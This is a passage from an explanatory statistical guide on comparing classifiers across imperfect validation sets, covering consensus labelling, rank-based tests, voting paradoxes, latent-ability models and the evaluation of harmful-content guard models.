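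Hanada and Futami split a single dataset into two populations: items that a classifier scores high and items it scores low. This avoids differences between datasets, but the method requires annotators to be equally accurate in both groups. That is doubtful if class members that get low scores are also harder for people to recognise.

### Scoring classifiers by their own consensus

Jung and Lease tested the Dawid-Skene method on ten classifiers from a 2011 TREC competition, which labelled 16,758 examples as relevant or not. They compared the estimated scores with scores based on 1,000 expert judgements from NIST:

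| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Kendall's tau of rankings | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The high correlations between scores are largely due to one very poor classifier. Its recall was 14%, while the others ranged from 75% to 91%, and almost any method would detect a gap that large. Ranking the classifiers is a harder test, and the method put about 16% of the pairs in the wrong order for accuracy. A much simpler approach did as well or better for accuracy. It built 1,000 sets of labels by taking each item's label from a randomly chosen classifier, and averaged the scores over them. Labels from crowd workers gave better rankings for precision, with a tau of 0.86.

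A consensus is more likely to work when the classifiers are more accurate than the people labelling the data. Cormack and Kołcz studied this case with 80,476 emails that had careful labels from TREC's organisers and at least two labels each from volunteers on a public website. The volunteers' labels differed from the organisers' on 6.9% of the emails, and two volunteers' labels for the same email differed on 10%. They treated the label most volunteers would choose as correct, and estimated error rates of 5.2% for a single volunteer and 2.7% for the organisers.

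They ran 17 spam filters, which learned from volunteers' labels, and fused the filters' scores into a new set of labels. They did this by logistic regression, which gives more weight to the filters whose scores are more informative. The best single filter then had three very different error rates:

| Labels used as the standard | Best filter's measured error |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' labels | 6.76% |
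| Organisers' labels | 1.82% |
| Fused labels | 0.85% |

A low error against the fused labels is weak evidence that the best filter is accurate, because that filter helped to produce them. Cormack and Kołcz therefore took the messages on which two sets of labels disagreed and counted which set matched a separate volunteer's label more often. This works even if the volunteer makes many mistakes, provided the volunteer's labels are better than chance and their errors are unrelated to those in either set. The volunteers' labels matched the best filter's more often than the organisers', but showed no clear difference between the filter and the fused labels. When the organisers' labels were used to compare those two, they matched the fused labels clearly more often.

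The choice of labels had little effect on the ranking by error rate. The same filter came first with every set of labels, and none of the reversals between sets was statistically significant. The choice had a much larger effect on the ranking by another common measure, the chance that a filter gives a random spam message a higher score than a random legitimate one. The best filter came first on this measure with the fused labels, but eighth with the volunteers' labels and tied for eighth with the organisers'. That may be because label errors are especially damaging to a confident filter's result on this measure. If somebody has labelled a legitimate message as spam, a filter that correctly gives it a very low score is marked wrong on nearly every comparison involving that message.

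The fused labels may give the better ranking, since they agree with the results by error rate. But Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge that these labels could partly reflect "group think", because all the filters rely on the text of the messages.

### A few trusted labels and many unlabelled items

Adding even a few trusted labels can improve on consensus alone. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that several classifiers output instead of only their yes-or-no answers. The method assumes that the classifiers typically give members a different combination of probabilities than non-members. It estimates the two patterns by alternating steps like Dawid and Skene's, with the trusted labels held fixed, and then calculates the probability that each unlabelled item is a member.

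In tests on medical records, online comments, other texts and molecules, the method estimated the accuracy of yes-or-no classifiers to within 1.5 percentage points on average, using 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items. The next best method had an average error of 3.4 points. Using 20 labels alone gives a standard error of about eight points for a classifier that is right 85% of the time. The method's advantage shrinks as trusted labels are added. The error from labelled data alone was 5.6 times as large as the method's with 20 labels, but only 1.6 times as large with 100.

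Dawid and Skene's method was one of the alternatives tested. Its error on predicting hospital admissions was so large that the researchers left it off their chart. They note that the method assumes errors are independent, which doesn't suit classifiers because their errors are often related.

These results support labelling a few items rather than relying on consensus alone. But an average error of 1.5 points is too large to separate two classifiers that are one point apart, unless the errors in their estimates cancel out. Twenty labels can also miss an uncommon shared mistake. If all the classifiers are wrong about the same 5% of items, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of them.

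### What agreement cannot reveal

Classifiers can agree perfectly and still be wrong, like the annotators who accept every paper that mentions poverty. The classifiers would give the same answers if the category really did cover every paper about poverty, so we can't determine from those answers alone whether they are right.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove this more generally for AI agents that screen items for a human expert. They assume that the agents' answers depend on the truth only through some shared representation of the item, such as whether it mentions poverty. The pattern of answers is then the same however that representation relates to the truth. If the agents' combined decision depends only on those answers, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. Adding agents that use the same representation doesn't narrow this range.

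The Dawid-Skene method may still produce precise error rates in this situation, but those rates measure how well each classifier detects the mention of poverty. Treating that hidden category as the intended one is an assumption that we can't use the answers to test.

If every classifier makes the same mistake, it distorts their estimated accuracies but not their ranking, because only the items they disagree on affect the comparison. The ranking can be wrong when most of the classifiers share a mistake that one avoids. For example, if five keyword queries and one language model label the same papers, scoring them against the consensus may count the queries' shared errors as correct and the model's correct labels as errors.

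One reply is to model the dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that has a term for each pair of judges, describing how strongly their votes go together once the true label is fixed. The strength can differ between members and non-members. They combined the votes of six language models on three tasks without using the correct labels to fit the model:

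| Task | Accuracy of combined labels, assuming independence | Accuracy, with dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 72% | 79% |
| Is a news summary correct? | 61% | 68% |

They also prove that assuming independence can cause errors that persist however many judges vote. In their example, most judges usually reject a non-member, but a fairly large minority accept it. The judges vote together on a member, so either nearly all accept it or nearly all reject it. Near-unanimous rejection therefore indicates a member, because non-members always get more accepting votes than that. A method that assumes independence instead treats it as overwhelming evidence of a non-member.

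These substantial gains show that shared errors are sometimes detectable from the votes. But the model relies on an assumed form of dependence between the judges' errors, and it still can't detect a mistake that every judge makes.

The other approach is to collect trusted labels where the classifiers' agreement would otherwise go unchecked. Chang and Zhang give an example in which three AI reviewers read 1,000 conference submissions. Between them they pass 200 to human experts, who accept 120. The experts don't judge the other 800, so the reviewers' combined recall could be anywhere from 13% (120/920), if all 800 are acceptable, to 100%, if none are.

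The overlap between the reviewers narrows this range. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not pass, the first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, and both found 6. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 36 papers, or one in six. If the two work independently, the first should also have found one in six of the papers that the second missed. The first found 30 of those, so the second should have missed about 180, which leaves 150 that no reviewer found. If the reviewers tend to find the same papers, which is more likely, the number is higher. The recall is then at most 120/270, or 44%.

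This limit depends on an assumption about how the papers found by different reviewers are related, and it would fail if each reviewer specialised in a different subject. Checking a random sample of 192 of the 800 rejected papers would estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence, without that assumption. The same sample size would be enough for 30 reviewers instead of three.

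In Chang and Zhang's example, experts judge every paper that the reviewers pass, so they would catch any passed by mistake. A team scoring classifiers by consensus doesn't have this check, so it would need to sample the papers that all the classifiers accept as well as those they all reject, because the mistaken poverty papers are among the accepted ones.

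## Comparing classifiers across several imperfect sets

A team may have scores on several validation sets but too few trusted labels to correct any of them. It can sometimes work out the classifiers' error rates from two sets, but only if each classifier errs equally often on both. A less demanding approach is to look for a classifier that does well on most of the sets. Different ways of combining the results can produce different winners from the same scores.

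### Why average scores mislead

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, accepts averaging each classifier's scores across sets when the problems are closely related, such as diagnosing one disease from different hospitals' records. Otherwise, a point gained on one set may not be worth the same as a point on another, and a single extreme score can outweigh the results on all the other sets.

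Sets with widely spread scores also have more influence on the averages. Among the six Sustainable Development Goal classifiers ranked below, micro-averaged F1 ranges from 36% to 55% on the Aurora survey and from 12% to 60% on the Chilean set. The Chilean set therefore influences the averages more, even though it has only about 1,200 papers, compared with 6,741 in the survey.

Label noise changes a set's influence too, because it shrinks the gaps between classifiers. In this invented example, A has the higher average accuracy until somebody replaces 40% of the labels in set 1 with random ones, which makes about 20% of them wrong:

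| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original labels | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
| B, original labels | 75% | 78% | 76.5% |
| A, noisy labels in set 1 | 71% | 70% | 70.5% |
| B, noisy labels in set 1 | 65% | 78% | 71.5% |

A still wins on set 1 and B on set 2, but B now has the higher average. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) calls adding random noise an irrelevant change, because it doesn't affect which classifier is better at either task.

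### Mean ranks

Demšar instead ranks the classifiers on each set and averages the ranks. The best classifier on a set gets rank 1, and tied classifiers share the average of their ranks. This avoids assuming that a one-point difference in F1 matters equally on every set, but it ignores how far apart the classifiers' scores are.

Eight of the ten classifiers that Kashnitsky and colleagues compared have scores on all five sets. Two of those are Elsevier's 2022 and 2023 versions, which are nearly identical to the 2021 one. Without them, the ranks by micro-averaged F1 are:

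| Classifier | Aurora survey | Aurora suggestions | Elsevier | Chile | OSDG | Mean rank | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland queries | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 54.2% |
| Aurora model | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 52.8% |
| Elsevier 2020 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.4 | 48.8% |
| Elsevier 2021 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.4 | 48.8% |
| Aurora queries, version 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 | 29.0% |
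| SIRIS queries | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 | 37.6% |

If all six were equally good, their mean ranks would differ only by chance and lie around 3.5. The Friedman test measures how far they depart from that. For *k* classifiers with mean ranks *R* on *N* sets, the statistic is

χ² = 12*N* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × [Σ*R*² − *k*(*k* + 1)²/4]

The test statistic here is 12.2. If the six classifiers were equally good, it would exceed 11.07 only about 5% of the time, so there is some evidence that they differ. The 5% figure is approximate, and Demšar's rule of thumb is to rely on it only with more than ten sets.

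The Nemenyi test then looks for pairs that differ. Two mean ranks must be at least this far apart:

critical difference = *q* × √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*))

For six classifiers, *q* is 2.850 at the 5% level, which gives a threshold of 3.37. The largest gap is 3.1, so the test can't separate any pair. In that case, Demšar advises concluding only that some of the classifiers differ, without saying which.

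Five sets are very few for this purpose. Auckland's queries beat the SIRIS queries on all five, but if the two were equally likely to win on each set, one or the other would win all five about 6% of the time. Six classifiers also form 15 pairs, which makes it more likely that at least one pair would show such a result by chance.

The threshold is lower when fewer comparisons are made. If a university already used the SIRIS queries and had decided in advance to compare the alternatives only with those, it could use the Bonferroni-Dunn test, which makes five comparisons instead of 15. The threshold would be 3.05, and Auckland's queries would count as significantly better. This lower threshold would not be valid if the university chose the question after seeing the table.

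The result also depends on how F1 is averaged. Aurora's model comes first by macro-averaged F1, with a mean rank of 1.7, and Auckland's queries come second with 2.0. Aurora's queries come last with 5.2, and the gap of 3.5 between them and Aurora's model is significant under the Nemenyi test.

### Changing the sets and the classifiers

These tests treat the five sets as independent, but the same researchers supplied the labels for both Aurora sets. According to Kashnitsky and colleagues, the survey set includes the suggested papers. Without the suggestions set, the Friedman statistic falls to 9.3 and is no longer significant. Without the survey set, it rises to 14.8, and the Nemenyi test separates Auckland's queries (mean rank 1.6) from Aurora's (6.0). A team that kept only one of the two related sets could therefore get either result, depending on which one it kept.

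Aurora and Elsevier also built three of the sets used to compare their own classifiers. On the other two, the Chilean set and OSDG, Auckland's queries have a better mean rank than Aurora's model (1.5 against 1.75) but a lower mean F1 score (53.5% against 54.0%). A Nemenyi test on two sets can't find a significant difference between any of the six classifiers, because their mean ranks can differ by at most 5 and the threshold is 5.3.

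The ranking may omit the best classifier. The South African model isn't in the table because it has no OSDG score, but it beats Auckland's queries on three of the other four sets and each of the other eight classifiers on most of those sets.

Adding more versions of one classifier changes everybody's mean rank. With Elsevier's 2022 and 2023 versions back in, the results for four of the classifiers are:

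| | Mean rank among six | Mean rank among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Auckland queries | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Aurora model | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Aurora queries, version 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| SIRIS queries | 5.0 | 7.0 |

Aurora's queries now have a better average rank than the SIRIS queries, even though the SIRIS queries beat them on four of the five sets. On the survey, the two extra Elsevier versions rank below Aurora's queries and above the SIRIS queries, so they lower only the SIRIS queries' rank. On the other sets they lower both. The largest gap in average rank is now 4.7, just over the new threshold of 4.696, so by the Nemenyi test Auckland's queries are significantly better than the SIRIS queries, although there is no new evidence about either.

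### Sets as voters

Ranking classifiers by their mean rank across validation sets is the same as the Borda count, an election method in which voters give candidates points according to their position. The validation sets are the voters and the classifiers are the candidates. As in an election, adding a classifier can change the overall order of two others even if those two keep the same order on every validation set.

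Another voting rule would avoid this. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for three or more candidates has some flaw of this general kind, and Zhang and Hardt adapted his theorem to benchmarks. No rule for combining rankings from several tasks can meet all these conditions:

- If every task ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always determines the overall ranking.
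- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two.
- The rule produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.

Mean ranks violate the third condition. Pairwise majority satisfies it by placing A above B if A beats B on more sets. This ranks the six classifiers in the order Auckland's queries, Aurora's model, Elsevier 2020, Elsevier 2021, the SIRIS queries and Aurora's queries. Adding Elsevier's later versions can't change their order.

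Pairwise majority can fail by going round in a circle, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show with three language models on formal logic questions. They treat accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters:

| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A search through the available measures found a cycle like this in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU test. Ordering models by their mean rank avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others.

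Gordienko and colleagues think a sound ranking is still possible. Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every conceivable combination of rankings, but real rankings often follow a pattern. For instance, when models are ordered from small to large, each measure may rank one size highest and rank models lower the further they are from that size in either direction. Pairwise majority then ranks the models without circles. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined, the rankings had this kind of pattern in all 57 subjects. A team can check its own results for circles before choosing a rule.

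Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks with more diverse tasks have less stable rankings. They measured diversity from 0, if all the tasks rank the models identically, to 1, if the rankings are unrelated. For benchmarks that average scores, they used an algorithm to search for the mixture of label noise that would change the overall ranking most.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that noise could reverse |
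|---|---|---|
| GLUE (nine similar language tasks) | 0.16 | 11% |
| OpenLLM (six varied tasks) | 0.82 | 54% |

Across the benchmarks, diversity and this sensitivity to label noise had a correlation of 0.96. For benchmarks that combine ranks, sensitivity was measured by adding weaker models instead of noise, and the correlation was 0.61. Both measurements used the worst cases that a search found, and ordinary noise would usually do less damage. But even when at least half of the labels in each OpenLLM task were unchanged, noise could move one model about 45 places in a list of 100.

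By the same measure, the five Sustainable Development Goal sets have a diversity of 0.51 for the six classifiers. Five similar sets could give a steadier ranking, but they may well share the same flaws.

### Counting the sets on which one classifier is better

Another option is to count the sets on which one classifier is reliably better than another. Researchers often do this by running a significance test on each set and counting the p-values below 0.05. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) simulated this with 100 independent sets and two equally good classifiers, and found at least one p-value below 0.05 in 96% of runs.

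Their safer method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To claim that a classifier is better on at least *u* of *N* sets, the *u*th smallest p-value multiplied by *N* − *u* + 1 must be no more than 0.05, and the same must hold for every smaller *u*. Here is an invented example with five sets:

| Better on at least | p-value | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 set | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
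| 2 sets | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 3 sets | 0.012 | 3 | 0.036 |
| 4 sets | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 |
| 5 sets | 0.200 | 1 | 0.200 |

Four of the p-values are below 0.05, but the method supports a claim about only three sets.

Demšar objects to counting significant wins. If one classifier beat another on 1,000 sets out of 1,000, but never significantly, the count would be zero even though luck could hardly explain the result. Dror and colleagues partly address this objection with a second version of their method, which combines the larger p-values using Fisher's method. They applied it to two programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. One program scored higher on all seven kinds of text, though only two of the differences were significant by themselves. Using the combined test, they concluded that it was better on at least five.

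Fisher's method requires independent sets. When Dror and colleagues simulated partly related sets, it found a false difference in 23% of runs, compared with 4.6% for the simpler method. Since the two Aurora sets are related, the simpler method would be the right one for the Sustainable Development Goal classifiers. Using it would require each classifier's answers for each paper, because the published F1 scores don't provide p-values.

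Neither version of the method can detect a classifier that wins on a set because the labels contain its own mistakes.

### Modelling how sets differ

A hierarchical Bayesian comparison treats the available validation sets as a sample from a larger population of possible sets. It estimates one classifier's average lead over another in that population and how much the lead varies from set to set. If a small set gives an unusual and uncertain result, the model moves that set's estimate towards the average.

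Relative to Aurora's model, Auckland's queries score −4, +7, +5, +5 and −6 points on the five sets, an average lead of 1.4 points. In a simple version of the statistical model that initially favors neither classifier and ignores sampling error within each set, Auckland's true average lead has a 69% probability of being above zero and a 95% interval of −6 to +9 points. Auckland's queries have a 58% probability of outscoring Aurora's model on another set of the same sort.

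These probabilities are easier to use than a result of "not significant", but they assume that the next set would resemble the first five. They also treat F1 points on different sets as comparable, which is the same problem that averages have.

Latent-ability models tackle the comparability problem by estimating how hard each set is. They are now a common way to combine benchmarks for large AI models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, although they had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. They assume that

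predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model of capability 2 would score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. The researchers found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Because only the differences between capability and difficulty matter, they fixed the WinoGrande benchmark at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

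This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, which is useful when some scores are missing. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar scale to track the price of AI services, partly because relying on any single benchmark would carry its defects into the results. The rankings can also be consistent across different sets of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler model to a different mix of benchmarks and closely matched the ranking published by Epoch AI, the research group behind much of Ho and colleagues' work.

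The scale assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If A has a higher capability than B, the formula predicts a higher score for A on every benchmark with a positive slope, so any reversal counts as an error. Ho and colleagues found some reversals that probably reflect real differences. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that required understanding images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

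For the Sustainable Development Goal classifiers, the formula could not explain why Aurora's queries come first on the survey and last on four other sets. It would assign the queries a low capability and discount their survey result, even though that result may matter to a user who needs few false matches.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) combines this approach with the Bayesian one. It estimates the capabilities of 733 model versions and gives each benchmark its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks have less influence. This helps if the erratic benchmarks are the bad ones, but if four benchmarks share a mistake and the fifth is correct, the fifth may look the noisiest and so have the least influence.

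The choice of statistical model for the scores affects the result. *Position* (2025) points out that two AI systems with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail different questions, because some questions count for more than others. Label errors can also keep a very capable system from reaching 100%, and the basic formula doesn't allow for this.

### Why more sets may not cancel bias

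With enough validation sets, independent biases cancel out, much as disagreements between assessors do over many search topics, but a bias that all the sets share remains.

Suppose A is truly two points better than B, and each set has its own bias for or against A, with a standard deviation of six points. In the last column, every set is also biased towards B by three points, perhaps because all the labellers relied on the same keywords.

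| Number of sets | Chance that A has the higher average, no shared bias | Chance with a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 35% |
| 50 | 99% | 12% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If validation sets share a bias that produces a wrong result, adding more of them makes that result look more certain. Agreement between sets is therefore stronger evidence when different people chose the items in different ways and labelled them without relying on the same tools.

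### Harmful content and differing policies

Guard models classify requests to a chatbot, or its replies, as safe or unsafe. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team tested its own guard model on many datasets. The model has a third category, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

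These are the F1 scores, in percent, for seven sets of English requests. The table includes one model from each of six families, in the larger size for Qwen3Guard:

| | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard | WildGuard | NemoGuard | LlamaGuard 3 | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 53.8 | 69.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
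| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 | 89.4 | 81.4 | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 80.7 | 86.8 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 83.7 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 75.2 | 99.0 | 60.6 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 81.6 | 76.4 | 54.2 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 70.4 |

Counting controversial requests as "safe" instead of "unsafe" raises Qwen3Guard's score by about 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 15 on Aegis. The model is the same in both cases, so the change comes from how well each policy for controversial requests matches the dataset's labels.

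Qwen3Guard ranks first in the report, with an average of 90.0%. That average uses whichever mode scored higher on each set, according to a note under the table. A company that kept to one mode would get 86.2% or 86.3%, slightly below PolyGuard. The higher figure is relevant to someone who knows in advance which mode suits their policy, but the other models' averages did not benefit from a choice of modes.

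The choice of mode also changes the result of the Friedman test. With Qwen3Guard fixed in one mode or the other, the statistic for the six models is 8.1 or 9.2, below the critical value of 11.07. Using whichever mode scores better on each set raises it to 13.3, above the critical value, and the Nemenyi test then finds a significant difference between Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma. Some of the sets are also poor at separating good models. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so a model that flagged everything would score 100% on both.

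*CourtGuard* (2026) also confirms that these datasets apply different policies. It rechecked samples from several safety benchmarks under one common policy and found that some labels had to change. Some of the original labels recorded whether an attack on a chatbot had worked, and others recorded whether a text broke a rule.

Even within one website, past decisions can differ from the written rules. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) examined moderation data from Reddit. Measured against human moderators' decisions, a classifier's F1 was only 46% on a random sample, but about 80% of its apparent misses were defensible under the written rules. About 6% of its decisions agreed with the moderators but could not be justified by the rules. The best classifier for predicting moderators' decisions may therefore differ from the best one for enforcing the rules.

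Researchers can separate the effect of the items from the effect of the labelling by varying one and holding the other fixed. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) does this for hate speech by giving classifiers different definitions for the same examples. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did it on a larger scale in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, for tests of whether language models comply with harmful requests. They took five benchmarks, each with its own requests and automatic scorer. Each of 13 language models answered every request once, and all five scorers judged that answer.

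Changing the scorer typically moved a model's rate of unsafe answers more than changing the requests did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 percentage points. That difference is only suggestive, because it held for just 8 of the 13 models. Individual scorers differed much more clearly. One benchmark's scorer labeled 97% of the answers to its own requests unsafe, while the other four labeled between 12% and 45% of the same answers that way.

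The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same ranks in all the combinations. Those in the middle moved more, and one model adapted for finance had ranks spanning nine of the 13 positions. The benchmarks produced similar rankings for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. An overall score would hide these differences in how dependable the rankings are.

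A ranking can be stable across random samples and still be wrong. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared five content moderators on seven benchmarks, and their ranking by macro-averaged F1 was the same in 92% of random samples with only 50 items per benchmark. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain much of the ranking, but this check can't detect problems with the labels or policies, because every sample used the same ones. So the study also drops each benchmark in turn and ranks the moderators again, to test whether the ranking depends on any single benchmark.

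*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guard models in eight areas of use and found that they specialised, with consistent results within each area. A company choosing a guard model for its personnel department would learn more from the results for that area than from an average over all eight.

### A procedure for choosing

A team that has several imperfect sets can proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at any scores, write down what the classifier is for. This should cover the definition of the category, the kind of items it will meet, and whether a false match or a miss does more harm. Choose the measure and the way of averaging to fit.
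2. For each set, record who chose the items and how, who labelled them and under which definition, and what flaws are known. Note any overlap with another set and any link to a classifier's developers.
3. Keep one version of each classifier in the ranking, and count overlapping sets as one. Decide which to keep without seeing the results.
4. Publish every classifier's score on every set with a margin of error, and show which scores are missing. An overall rank or average can accompany this table but shouldn't replace it.
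5. Repeat the comparison without the sets that the classifiers' developers made, and then without each of the others in turn.
6. Name a winner only if the same classifier leads on the sets that suit the purpose, by more than chance would explain, and keeps its lead in these checks. If it doesn't, publish a shortlist and say that the evidence can't separate the classifiers on it.

The published scores don't show which general-purpose classifier of research on the Sustainable Development Goals would be best for a university. A reasonable shortlist would be Auckland's queries, Aurora's model and the South African model. The university could run all three on its own papers and have people label a random sample of the papers on which they disagree, since only these affect the comparison. The labellers would apply the university's own definition, without seeing which classifier gave which answer.
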